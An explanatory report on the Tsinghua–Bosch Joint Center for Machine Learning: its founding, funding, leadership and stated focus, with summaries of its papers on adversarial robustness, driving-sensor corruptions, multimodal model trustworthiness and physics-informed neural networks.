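# The Tsinghua–Bosch Joint Center for Machine Learning

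## What the center is: founding, funding, people and stated focus

The Tsinghua–Bosch Joint Research Center for Machine Learning is a research unit at Tsinghua University in Beijing, funded by the German engineering company Bosch. The two partners set it up in March 2020 for five years and announced a five-year extension in November 2024. Its director is Zhu Jun, a professor in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Members of his research group, TSAIL (Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning), often list the center among their affiliations on papers, usually as the "Tsinghua-Bosch Joint ML Center".

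Tsinghua is one of the world's strongest universities in artificial intelligence. The Wire China (2026) calls it "one of the main engines fueling China's AI talent boom". Bosch sells car parts, industrial machinery, household goods, and energy and building technology. In 2017 it founded the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), an in-house research unit that also runs the company's partnerships with universities. China is a large part of Bosch's engineering base. The company's chairman, Stefan Hartung, said that about 10,000 of its 56,000 people there were engineers, mathematicians, physicists and software developers (Fan, 2025, *Bosch sanguine on country's booming AI development*).

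Zhu earned all his degrees at Tsinghua, finishing his doctorate under the computer scientist Zhang Bo in 2009. He returned in 2011 after two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on statistical machine learning, particularly Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate and revise it as data come in.

### What "joint research center" means at Tsinghua

Tsinghua University's *Joint Research Institutes*, a page for prospective company partners, describes the university's standard arrangement for such ventures. The university provides most of the researchers and some existing equipment, while the company provides research funds, new equipment and a few researchers. A management committee with leaders from both sides distributes the funds and selects and plans the projects. Companies can choose between a five-year center at university level and a three-year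 center at department level.

The Bosch center looks like a university-level one because it has a five-year term, a vice-president of the university signed the agreement, and its name contains no department. In Tsinghua University's *清华大学已撤销科研机构名单* (2020), a list of research units that the university had closed by the end of April 2020, a venture between a single department and a company normally has the department in brackets in its title. The computer science department's old center with Cisco follows that pattern, but the university's centers with Boeing and Toyota do not. Tsinghua University (2018) described the Toyota center as its first university-level joint institution with an overseas partner. The Toyota center's management committee held its 25th meeting in April 2018, so these committees can remain active for a long time.

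Neither partner specified the Bosch center's legal form when announcing it, but judging by comparable centers, it is almost certainly not an independent legal entity. In Tsinghua University's *Univeristy Industry Collaboration*, the Department of Automation describes its joint center with Apple as a "virtual" institution that relies on the department, and its joint center with the medical data company Yidu Cloud as "a non independent legal entity". Another Chinese university, Central South University, has similar rules for its joint institutes with companies. Under its *中南大学校企联合研究机构管理办法（试行）* (2019), such an institute is not a legal person and is not part of the university's formal structure. Its first contract lasts three to five years, after which the partners may renew it.

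On that model, the Bosch center exists within the university under a fixed-term contract. It would have no employees of its own, so researchers who list it as an affiliation on a paper would be Tsinghua professors, Tsinghua students or Bosch employees taking part in a shared program. In practice, the center's home at Tsinghua is the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Both professors whom Bosch names as partners work there, and Bosch's separate donation for professorships went to the same department.

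Renewal is not automatic either. The closed units include a venture with Huawei (2002–2005), which ended within a single five-year term, and ventures with Intel (2004–2014) and Toshiba (2008–2018), which lasted longer. The Bosch center is one of many at Tsinghua, which had 111 joint research institutions at the end of 2021, according to JW Insights, a Chinese technology news service.

### The agreements and the money

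The partners signed on 6 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, over a video link between Beijing, Shanghai and Renningen, the German town where Bosch has its research campus. In its notice of the event, Tsinghua University called this its first online signing ceremony.

There were two agreements. You Zheng, a vice-president of Tsinghua, and Thomas Kropf, the president of Bosch's corporate research, signed the one that established the center. Yuan Wei of the Tsinghua University Education Foundation and Chen Yudong, the president of Bosch's Chinese holding company, Bosch (China) Investment Ltd., signed the other, the "Bosch AI Professor Donation", to support professors of AI in the computer science department. The center, a research collaboration, is therefore legally separate from the professorships, which are funded by a gift, although the partners announced them together and Zhu now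 holds a post under each.

Tsinghua's notice contains no figures. The Chinese financial news service Yicai Global put the center's budget at CNY 50 million (then about $7.2 million) over five years and the donation at CNY 5 million (Tang, 2020, *Bosch, Tsinghua University to Research AI Together*).

Bosch and Tsinghua renewed their agreement in November 2024, about four months before the first term was due to end. According to Adsale Plastics Network's *Bosch and Tsinghua University extend collaboration on AI research* (2024), Bosch would contribute another CNY 50 million, about €6 million, over five more years. MarkLines' *Bosch, Tsinghua University renew AI research cooperation agreement*, a report for the car industry, gives the same sum and term. If the second term directly follows the first, it will last until March 2030.

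Reports differ on who paid for the first term. Tang wrote that the two partners would spend the CNY 50 million, while Adsale Plastics Network wrote that Bosch had invested it. Adsale's account is more likely to be right, because the company provides the research funds in the university's usual arrangement, and Tang's Yicai report relayed an article from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The two accounts may not conflict, since Tsinghua's researchers would do most of the spending whoever supplied the cash. But neither report quotes the contract, and Tsinghua may have counted staff time or equipment as its own contribution.

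If the Adsale version is correct, Bosch has committed CNY 105 million, made up of two terms of CNY 50 million each and the donation of CNY 5 million. The center's share is CNY 10 million a year, twice the CNY 5 million that Central South University normally requires from a company that wants a joint institute. Bosch's *2020 年国际消费电子展* (2020), a press release from January 2020, puts the company's annual spending on software development at €3.7 billion. The center costs Bosch about €1.2 million a year, or roughly 0.03% of that.

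The dates given for the professorships differ. Bosch signed the donation in March 2020, but Adsale Plastics Network reported that the company had funded two academic chairs "since 2022", each for five years. The simplest explanation is that Bosch promised the money in 2020 and the first appointment followed two years later. This fits with Zhu's Tsinghua homepage, *Jun Zhu*, where he dates his Bosch AI Professorship "from 2022". If the CNY 5 million pays for both chairs, it comes to CNY 500,000 per chair per year. A five-year appointment from 2022 would end in 2027, so Zhu's chair and the center are now on different schedules.

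The leaders of Tsinghua and Bosch have remained on good terms. Tsinghua University's *President Li Luming meets with Stefan Hartung* reports a meeting on 23 April at which Li cited the center as an example of the partnership. The notice gives no year, but it is probably 2026, because Tsinghua University's *President Li Luming meets RWTH Aachen Rector Professor Ulrich Rüdiger* (2026) places Li in another meeting with a German delegation on the same day that year. This evidence is circumstantial. The two sides also signed a memorandum on Tsinghua's program on carbon neutrality and energy systems, but it did not extend the center or add to its budget. Zhang Bo, Zhu's former doctoral supervisor, attended the signing.

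### Who runs it

Zhu has been director since the start. Tsinghua University's *Professional Activities*, a page on his appointments, lists him as director "from 2020" with no end date. The page is undated, but its latest entries are from 2023, so it is good evidence for the first term and weaker evidence for the second. A speaker's biography that Tsinghua University (2026) posted at the end of May 2026 still lists him as a Bosch AI Professor, and also as associate dean of the university's new AI college, but does not mention the directorship. Speakers' biographies leave out a great deal, so the omission doesn't suggest that he has stepped down, but his directorship in 2026 is unconfirmed.

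Bosch Center for AI's web page on its university partnerships, *Academic Collaborations*, lists Jie Tang alongside Zhu as a Tsinghua partner in the center, though only Zhu has the title of director. Tang, a professor and associate chair of the computer science department, works on data mining and social networks and leads an online system for analyzing research networks, which Bosch says has more than 20 million users.

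The holder of the second Bosch chair is unconfirmed. Jie Tang is the obvious candidate because Bosch presents him alongside Zhu. Bosch does not call Tang a Bosch AI Professor on that page, but it does not call Zhu one either, so the missing title doesn't show whether Tang holds the chair.

Bosch's people at the center appear to be BCAI research staff in China. Since at least December 2024, Bosch has advertised posts in Beijing with the tag 清华合作 ("Tsinghua cooperation"). One was for work on vision-language models, which handle images and text together (*AI Research Scientist*, 2024), and another was for applying AI to partial differential equations and materials (*AI4Science Research Scientist(清华合作)_CR*, 2025). Undated adverts with the same tag cover generating images and video (*AI Research Scientist*) and compressing models to run on less hardware (*Research Scientist*). In the two dated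 adverts, Bosch expects the recruit to work closely with researchers at a leading Chinese university, publish papers and apply for patents. This matches the Tsinghua arrangement in which the company contributes "a few of researchers". However, the adverts do not name the center, and Bosch could have other projects with Tsinghua.

### What the partners said it would study

People sometimes describe the center as devoted to "robust, interpretable and trustworthy" machine learning. Defining these terms first, along with "probabilistic", which matters more, makes it easier to check that description against what the partners wrote.

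A model is robust if it stays accurate when something disturbs its inputs. The disturbance can be accidental, such as snow in front of a car's camera, or deliberate, such as an attacker altering an image to mislead the model. Martineau (2018), introducing the *3Q* interview with the MIT researcher Aleksander Madry, uses the word in its engineering sense, for systems that are reliable in most situations and can withstand outside interference.

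Explainable or interpretable machine learning (the terms are near-synonyms) covers methods that let people see why a model gave an output. If a model rejects a part on a production line based on a camera image, an explanation might be a map showing the scratch that led to the rejection.

Probabilistic machine learning represents uncertainty with probability distributions instead of giving single answers. A probabilistic model of the same production line would estimate the chance that the part is faulty and, ideally, indicate when there was data on too few similar parts for the estimate to be reliable.

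Authors differ on what "trustworthy" machine learning includes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), divides it into robustness, interpretability and generalization (good performance on data unlike the training data). Others add fairness and privacy. Under the tutorial's definition, trustworthiness already includes robustness and interpretability, so the popular description of the center is partly redundant.

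Tsinghua's own statement of purpose in 2020 was much broader. The center would work on "the basic theories and key technologies of machine learning" and seek breakthroughs in areas such as intelligent manufacturing. Kropf, speaking for Bosch at the ceremony, talked about getting AI into industrial use faster. Almost any machine learning project would fit these aims. Tang added one specific topic close to Zhu's specialty, probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a statistical model as a computer program and general-purpose software works out what the data imply about it.

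Bosch Center for AI published the fullest list, on a page that dates from March 2022 or later. It has five research topics:

- probabilistic deep learning
- explainable machine learning
- meta-learning, in which a system uses experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones faster
- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic
- natural language processing

The applications are optimization in manufacturing and "highly automated driving". The 2020 announcements did not mention driving. By the time of the renewal, the wording was general again, and Adsale Plastics Network mentioned only industrial AI and applications related to machine learning. Industrial use is the only focus common to all these descriptions, and probabilistic methods are the only specific research topic in both Yicai's report and Bosch's list.

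Of the words "interpretable", "robust" and "trustworthy" in the popular description, only "interpretable" has a basis in Bosch's list, where it appears as "explainable". On the same page, Bosch describes its partnership with Carnegie Mellon as research in "robust Deep Learning" that complements its work on "robust, safe, and explainable AI". Bosch probably would have used "robust" for the Beijing center too if it had considered robustness the center's assignment.

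Bosch's publicity from the time does use the word "trust". The company's slogan for the CES electronics show in January 2020, two months before the signing, was about building trust in AI, and in the press release Bosch promised "safe, reliable" AI in its products. However, this message was about the whole company and predated the center. The closest wording in material on the Tsinghua partnership is in the vision-language job advert of December 2024, in which Bosch sought someone to improve the "safety and controllability" of models.

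Robustness is better documented as one of Zhu's interests than as part of the center's mandate. Bosch's profile of him includes adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defenses against them. In GESDA's *Jun Zhu* (2025), a profile for the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, he lists "adversarial robustness" among his current interests, directly after probabilistic machine learning. A director with those interests would probably bring them to the center, and Bosch had reason to welcome them. In *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性*, a review of robustness in engineering systems, 金, 陈 and colleagues (2026) describe a "robustness gap" between ordinary neural networks, which are fragile, and the robustness engineers need. They count this gap among the main obstacles to wider use. The fields they examine include industrial manufacturing and automated driving, the two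 applications Bosch lists for the center.

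## Research on robustness published under the center's name

Bosch did not list robustness among the center's topics, but Zhu's group has published work on it under the center's name since at least 2021. "Under the center's name" means only that a paper lists the center among the authors' affiliations, usually alongside other Tsinghua units. The affiliation does not show who funded the work or which authors took part in the program with Bosch.

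The papers cover robustness to deliberate and accidental disturbances, which need different tests. Testers measure robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model, by looking for the most damaging change within a set limit. They measure robustness to common corruptions, such as sensor noise or motion blur, by applying many typical disturbances and averaging the results. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

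### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, studied what they call arguably the most effective defense against adversarial examples. In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked versions of its training images instead of the originals. Mathematically, this is a minimization with a maximization inside it:

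$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $f_\theta$ is the network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. $S(x_i)$ is the set of all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the image in this set with the highest loss. The defender adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low even on that image, which is the outer minimization.

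Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in $S(x_i)$ and repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the permitted set, the method moves the image back inside. Dong and colleagues took ten such steps for each image before updating the network. In most of their experiments $\epsilon$ was 8/255. Digital images store each color value as a number from 0 to 255, so the attacker could change each value by at most 8, a difference that is hard to see.

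In 2020, Rice and colleagues identified a weakness in adversarial training called robust overfitting. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the updates), accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall and keeps falling, while accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. The standard remedies for ordinary overfitting worked no better than stopping training early, and there was no good explanation of the cause.

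Dong and colleagues tested how much a network can memorize. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so the network could fit them only by memorizing them. Standard adversarial training failed to converge. TRADES, a variant that also trains on the original images and penalizes the network for changing its prediction under attack, reached almost 100% accuracy on the training set. Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorize attacked images with random labels. The standard method failed because its gradients, which determine the direction of each update, were unstable. When the researchers mixed in the loss on the original images early in training, the standard method converged too.

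They then argued that memorization causes robust overfitting. Training normally uses "one-hot" labels, which assign 100% probability to the correct class and zero to every other. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, such as a blurry cat that looks like a dog. After the worst permitted change, such an image no longer justifies complete confidence in either class, so its one-hot label acts like a wrong, or "noisy", label. Late in training the network memorizes these hard cases, which makes it less robust on new images.

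The authors offered two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting did not occur when they made $\epsilon$ small, as one would expect if the labels become inappropriate only under larger changes. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by the loss each image caused under attack. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 would mean identical order), so some images are harder because of the dataset, not because of chance in training one network.

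Neither result is conclusive. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the whole task easier, which might prevent overfitting for other reasons, and the agreement between rankings doesn't show that memorizing the hard images causes the harm. The comparison of remedies is better evidence.

The authors' own remedy is temporal ensembling, a technique borrowed from work on learning with few or unreliable labels. For each image, the program keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's past predictions:

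$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

It then adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared distance between the current prediction on the attacked image and this average. For an easy image, the average already gives the label a high probability, so the penalty changes little. When the image is hard, the average is less certain, and the penalty limits how far training on the label pushes the network toward full confidence.

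The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. "Best" is the point in training when the network was most robust, and "last" is the end of training.

| Training method | Best, under attack (%) | Last, under attack (%) | Last, unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
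| Standard adversarial training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 84.82 |
| With label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 85.16 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 82.22 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 81.86 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 | 85.26 |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 82.79 |

Temporal ensembling cut the decline from 5.90 points to 0.97. Label smoothing, which makes every label less confident by the same small amount, left most of the decline in place. Co-teaching, which filters out examples that seem to have bad labels, removed most of it but reduced overall accuracy because the network had less to learn from. The last two results fit the claim that the decline comes from particular hard images.

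The case for temporal ensembling as a practical method is weaker. Dong and colleagues wrote that it achieved better robustness than the alternatives. This is true of the "best" column, but they used the test set to choose the best point for each method, which someone deploying a model could not do. At the end of training, two other methods were slightly more robust under AutoAttack, and one of them, distillation with weight averaging, was also about 2.5 points more accurate on unaltered images.

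### How far the defenses have come

These results are now five years old. The best published defenses are much stronger, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which uses results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. It lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8/255. The most robust one classifies 75.28% of the test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. It still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, including some it gets wrong without one. The listed models date from 2018 to 2024, so there may be better ones by now.

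Defended models are also still less accurate on ordinary images. The leader is 5.9 points behind the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5%. Bunzel also compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.59 points. He argues that most papers on defenses do not report this gap, so a company deciding whether to use a defense cannot see how much accuracy it would lose.

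Much of the improvement since 2021 probably comes from larger networks. The leader, a WideResNet-94-16, is far bigger than the ResNet-18 in the table above. Scores on smaller networks have improved less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes tests of FTA2C, another defense from 2026, on the mid-sized WideResNet-34-10. FTA2C's lowest CIFAR-10 scores were between 48% and 50%, depending on the training method, about what Dong and colleagues achieved with a smaller network in 2021. The comparison is rough, since the hardest attack may have differed between the papers and FTA2C may not be the best recent defense.

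### Common corruptions in driving

The main paper on common corruptions concerns automated driving, one of the two applications Bosch lists for the center. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues tested software that locates cars, pedestrians and cyclists around a vehicle and draws a three-dimensional box around each. They presented the paper in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The first author, Yinpeng Dong, also led the memorization study.

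Some of these detectors use only cameras, which capture color and detail but not distance. Others use only LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a cloud of points. "Fusion" detectors combine the two. The authors designed 27 corruptions in five groups:

- weather (4), such as snow and fog
- sensors (10), such as noise, missing points or a narrowed field of view
- motion (3), such as blur
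- objects (8), such as distorted shapes
- alignment (2), where the camera and the LiDAR disagree about position or time

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 135 variants. The authors applied them to three public driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, and called the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. They evaluated 24 detectors, counting a design twice if they tested it on two datasets.

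Their main measure of robustness is relative corruption error, the share of a detector's normal score that it loses:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Average precision (AP) is a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original data, and $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{cor}}$ is the average over all corruptions and severities. On nuScenes-C, which averages the score over ten types of object, the score of the camera-only detector BEVFormer fell from 41.65 to 22.79, a relative corruption error of (41.65 − 22.79) / 41.65, or 45%. The score of BEVFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR, fell from 68.45 to 61.03, a relative corruption error of 11%.

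Dong and colleagues warn that such averages are not directly comparable across sensor types, because the LiDAR corruptions do not apply to camera-only detectors. The contrast is larger when BEVFusion is averaged over only the 12 corruptions used for BEVFormer. Its average is then 62.40, a loss of about 9%.

Motion corruptions lowered scores the most overall. On nuScenes-C, LiDAR-only detectors lost more than half of their score and fusion detectors lost about 30%. Much of this loss comes from one corruption, errors in "motion compensation". A moving car collects the points of a single scan from slightly different positions, and its software corrects for this using an estimate of the car's own movement. Small errors in this estimate reduced BEVFusion's score to 27.57 and that of TransFusion, another fusion detector, from 66.38 to 9.01. Motion blur in the camera images left both detectors within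 four points of their normal scores. The ranking of corruptions also depends on the size chosen for each disturbance, and there is no natural scale for comparing the severity of an error in the car's position with that of a given amount of snow.

Snow and rain lowered every detector's score on KITTI-C by more than 35%, while most detectors on nuScenes-C still performed well. The authors think this is because the nuScenes training data already includes rain. Camera-only detectors were the exception; BEVFormer, for example, scored only 5.73 in simulated snow.

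Combining sensors helps most when only one of them is disturbed. With Gaussian (random) noise in the camera images, BEVFormer fell to 15.04, but BEVFusion still scored 64.44 because it also uses LiDAR. When a disturbance affects both sensors, the advantage can disappear. In snow on KITTI-C, the fusion detector Focals Conv fell from 85.88 to 34.77, while PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, fell from 84.39 to 52.35. Fusion detectors also differ in which sensor they depend on more. FUTR3D lost more than the others when the images were noisy, but it had the highest score of all when errors in motion compensation distorted the LiDAR points.

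Data augmentation, which means training on artificially altered copies of the data, mostly failed to make the detectors more robust to corrupted data. The largest gain on KITTI-C was less than one point, for the LiDAR detector SECOND. Every method tested on PV-RCNN lowered its average score under corruption, and combined alterations of images and points lowered Focals Conv's score from 71.87 to 55.32 at best and 25.07 at worst. Detectors that do well on clean data also tend to do well on corrupted data, and these alterations hurt performance on clean data.

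All 27 corruptions are synthetic, and Dong and colleagues accept that a gap between them and real conditions "inevitably" exists. Real snow changes how people drive as well as what a camera records, and a real car may encounter bad weather and an unusual object at the same time. They argue that real data on rare conditions is scarce because it is expensive to collect, and that it often comes from different cities, vehicles and sensors, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Synthetic corruptions let a researcher change one thing at a time. They also compared simulated weather with real weather and reported consistent results.

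That check supports them for LiDAR and fusion detectors but much less for cameras. BEVFusion scored 66.13 in simulated rain and 68.71 on the real rainy scenes in nuScenes. BEVFormer scored 24.97 in simulated rain and 43.95 in real rain, slightly better than its score on sunny scenes. The authors acknowledge that realistic images of bad weather are difficult to synthesize, but point out that the detectors still rank in much the same order. That supports using the benchmark to rank detectors, but it doesn't support the size of the camera-only losses. BEVFormer's 45% loss is probably too pessimistic, at least for rain.

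Other researchers have also used the benchmark. In a survey of the field, *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C and also found those with several sensors more robust. They note that manufacturers may still prefer cameras because a camera costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a LiDAR system costs tens of thousands or more. The survey is two years old, so it is less clear how the newest detectors would score, but the "robustness gap" that 金, 陈 and colleagues described in 2026 suggests that the problem remains.

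### Newer safety papers that name the center

In the summer of 2025, after the first five-year term had ended, Zhu's group still named the center in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which lists it as the "Tsinghua-Bosch Joint Center for ML". The paper presents a defense against adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in a real scene, for example on an object near a road, to mislead a vision system. Most defenses examine a single image and rely on assumptions about what the attack will look like. This one lets the system move its camera and look again. One network combines the views into a running estimate of what is in the scene, and a second chooses the next movement. Training rewards the second network for movements that reduce prediction errors and uncertainty over several steps, so it learns to seek viewpoints from which the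 patch no longer works.

Yang and colleagues report that their defense reduced the success rate of attacks by 95% across tasks that include face recognition and object detection for driving, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Such attacks are a more realistic threat than an attacker who adjusts every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. The defense needs time for a second look, which a fast-moving car may not have.

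The group has also moved from image classifiers to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests for these models. The extended version, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. It defines robustness to include both natural and adversarial disturbances. Both papers name the center in their affiliations.

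The authors tested 30 models, seven of them proprietary. The open models were generally less trustworthy than the proprietary ones, and more capable models were not reliably more trustworthy. Images also created new weaknesses. For example, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only question could change a model's answer. The authors also examined eight existing remedies and found none that improved trustworthiness in every respect. Methods against false statements did not reduce safety risks, and training a model to refuse harmful requests tended to make it less helpful.

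Zhang and colleagues propose combining training on step-by-step reasoning about risks with a more robust image encoder, the component that turns a picture into data the language model can use. This raised the overall score of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, from 48.45 to 69.66, above the previous best open model's 66.29. They designed both the test and the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

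The group does not name the center on all its safety papers. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reason about the risks of a request before answering, which made them better at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The February 2025 preprint gives the Tsinghua authors' affiliation only as "Tsinghua University". But six of its ten authors, including Zhu, also wrote the multimodal study that named the center six months later, and both papers use reasoning to improve safety. The difference may reflect how much detail the authors put in the affiliation line, so a count of papers that name the center would be a poor measure of how much safety research it does.

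## Research on probabilistic and physics-based methods

The clearest evidence that Bosch staff did research with Zhu's group comes from physics-based machine learning, which uses neural networks to solve the equations behind simulations of heat, airflow and stress. The subject fits the stated aim of optimizing manufacturing, though it is not on Bosch's list of research topics for the center. At least two papers list the center as an affiliation and have a Bosch co-author, Ze Cheng. The 2022 paper lists Cheng at BCAI, and the 2023 paper lists Cheng at Bosch's Chinese holding company.

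### Partial differential equations in engineering

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes over space and time. The heat equation, for example, links a point's rate of warming to how the temperature varies around it. An engineer also needs boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the edges of the object. A surface might stay at a fixed temperature, let no heat through, or lose heat to the surrounding air.

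For most real shapes, no formula gives the solution. Engineers usually use the finite element method, which divides the object into a mesh of small pieces and calculates an approximate solution. According to *GNOT* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one simulation can take from seconds to days, and designing a product can take many simulations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants to try every combination of ten values for each of three wing properties, which takes 1,000 simulations.

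### Training a network to satisfy an equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position, and a time if needed, and outputs the temperature or other quantity there. It can learn without any solved examples, because the training program can check its output against the equation itself. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Hard-Constraint Framework for Solving Geometrically Complex PDEs*, illustrate this with Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures in a square with no heat source. If the left edge has a known temperature $g(x_2)$, the loss is

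$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \left|\Delta \hat u(x^{(i)};\theta)\right|^2 + \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \left|\hat u(0, x_2^{(j)};\theta) - g(x_2^{(j)})\right|^2$$

Here $\hat u$ is the network's estimate and $\Delta \hat u$ is the sum of its second derivatives, which is zero for an exact solution. The first term penalizes violations of the equation at $N_f$ points in the square. The second penalizes wrong temperatures at $N_b$ points on the edge.

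The two terms compete, and training can reduce the first much faster than the second, which leaves a function that satisfies the equation but has the wrong values at the boundaries. The problem is worse for complicated objects because they have more boundaries. Liu and colleagues cite a heat exchanger with 1,260 boundary conditions.

Their remedy is to build the boundary conditions into the formula for the solution, as a "hard constraint". In the square, they write

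$$\hat u(x_1, x_2) = g(x_2) + x_1\,\mathrm{NN}(x_1, x_2)$$

where NN is the network. On the left edge $x_1$ is zero, so the temperature is correct whatever the network outputs, and the loss no longer needs its second term.

A boundary condition is harder to build in when it involves the temperature gradient, as it does for a surface that loses heat to the air. The method treats the gradient as a separate unknown, $p = \nabla u$, which turns the condition into a linear equation in $u$ and $p$ that can be solved exactly and built in. The loss then needs a few extra terms to keep $p$ equal to the real gradient. The heat exchanger would need six, in place of 1,260 boundary terms.

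They tested the method on a two-dimensional battery pack with cells and cooling pipes. Each method predicted the temperature throughout the pack over time. They trained the networks with 8,192 points inside the pack, plus boundary and starting points for the methods that needed them, and compared the predictions with a finite element solution at 146,487 points. The table gives the mean percentage error.

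| Method | Start | Halfway | End | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PINN | 128.21 | 11.65 | 4.47 | 24.82 |
| PINN with rebalanced loss terms | 106.05 | 8.94 | 4.09 | 19.76 |
| PINN with the pack split into overlapping parts | 70.33 | 8.13 | 5.87 | 14.74 |
| Older hard-constraint method (PFNN) | 0.02 | 79.64 | 84.60 | 68.29 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.02 | 5.38 | 3.77 | 5.10 |

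The new method has by far the lowest average error, but much of its advantage comes from the start of the period, when its formula guarantees the right temperatures. By the end, the plain PINN is less than a percentage point behind. PFNN also starts with the right temperatures but then does badly, so exact initial conditions alone do not ensure accuracy.

The method is also sensitive to two settings that control how quickly the influence of the built-in conditions fades with distance and time. Across the 16 combinations tested, average errors ranged from 5.10% to 48.56%. The main result comes from the best combination, and ten of the 16 were worse than the plain PINN. An engineer with a new design would have to choose the settings without a finished simulation to check them against.

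In a second test, on airflow around a wing section, the error was 34% for the main component of the air's velocity and 19% for the pressure, compared with 51% and 24% for the best competing results. This is a clear improvement, but the errors are still too large for most design work.

### Learning to solve many problems at once

A standard PINN solves one problem, so an engineer who changes the shape of the battery has to train it again. A neural operator learns the general relationship between problems and their solutions, so it can predict the solution for a new shape, material or heat source in a single pass. But it needs solved examples for training, which means running many conventional simulations first. Hao and colleagues generated their examples with COMSOL, a commercial simulation package.

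Researchers at the center designed GNOT, the General Neural Operator Transformer, for problems with irregular shapes, several kinds of input, and regions that behave very differently. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Separate small networks encode each input, such as the shape of the boundary or the properties of a material. GNOT then uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the encoded inputs at each point where the engineer wants a solution.

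Ordinary attention compares every point with every other, which is too expensive for a mesh with up to millions of points. GNOT rearranges the calculation:

$$z_t = \alpha_t\,\tilde q_t \cdot \Big(\sum_i \tilde k_i \otimes v_i\Big)$$

The vector $\tilde q_t$ represents the point in question, $\tilde k_i$ and $v_i$ represent the inputs, and $\alpha_t$ is a scaling factor. The sum in brackets is the same for every point, so the program computes it only once. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of points rather than to its square.

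GNOT also contains several "expert" networks and weights them by location, so different experts can specialize in different parts of an object. In a test on heat flow through three regions with different properties, the error was 3.7% with three experts, 4.2% with one, and 4.7% with eight.

The table compares some of the results with those of the best of five other neural operators on each problem. The figures are average relative errors in percent.

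| Problem | GNOT | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simple benchmark on a square (Darcy2d) | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Solid with an irregular hole | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Airflow over a wing section | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| Heat flow through several regions | 2.56 | 14.5 |
| Three-dimensional heatsink, temperature | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| Three-dimensional heatsink, air velocity | 14.2–18.8 | 32.3–37.1 |

GNOT roughly halved the error on several problems, and only one of the alternatives could handle the problems in the last three rows. However, its errors are largest on the heatsink, the problem most like a real industrial component. Hao and colleagues describe the velocity predictions there as failures, and the temperature error is even higher. They suggest that building in knowledge of the physics might help.

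Cheng worked with Zhu's group on other papers too. *Bi-level Physics-Informed Neural Networks for PDE Constrained Optimization using Broyden's Hypergradients* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), with Cheng as last author, uses PINNs to search for the best design instead of simulating a given one. Cheng also co-wrote *NUNO* (2023), which divides irregular data into blocks and converts each to a regular grid so that faster methods can process it.

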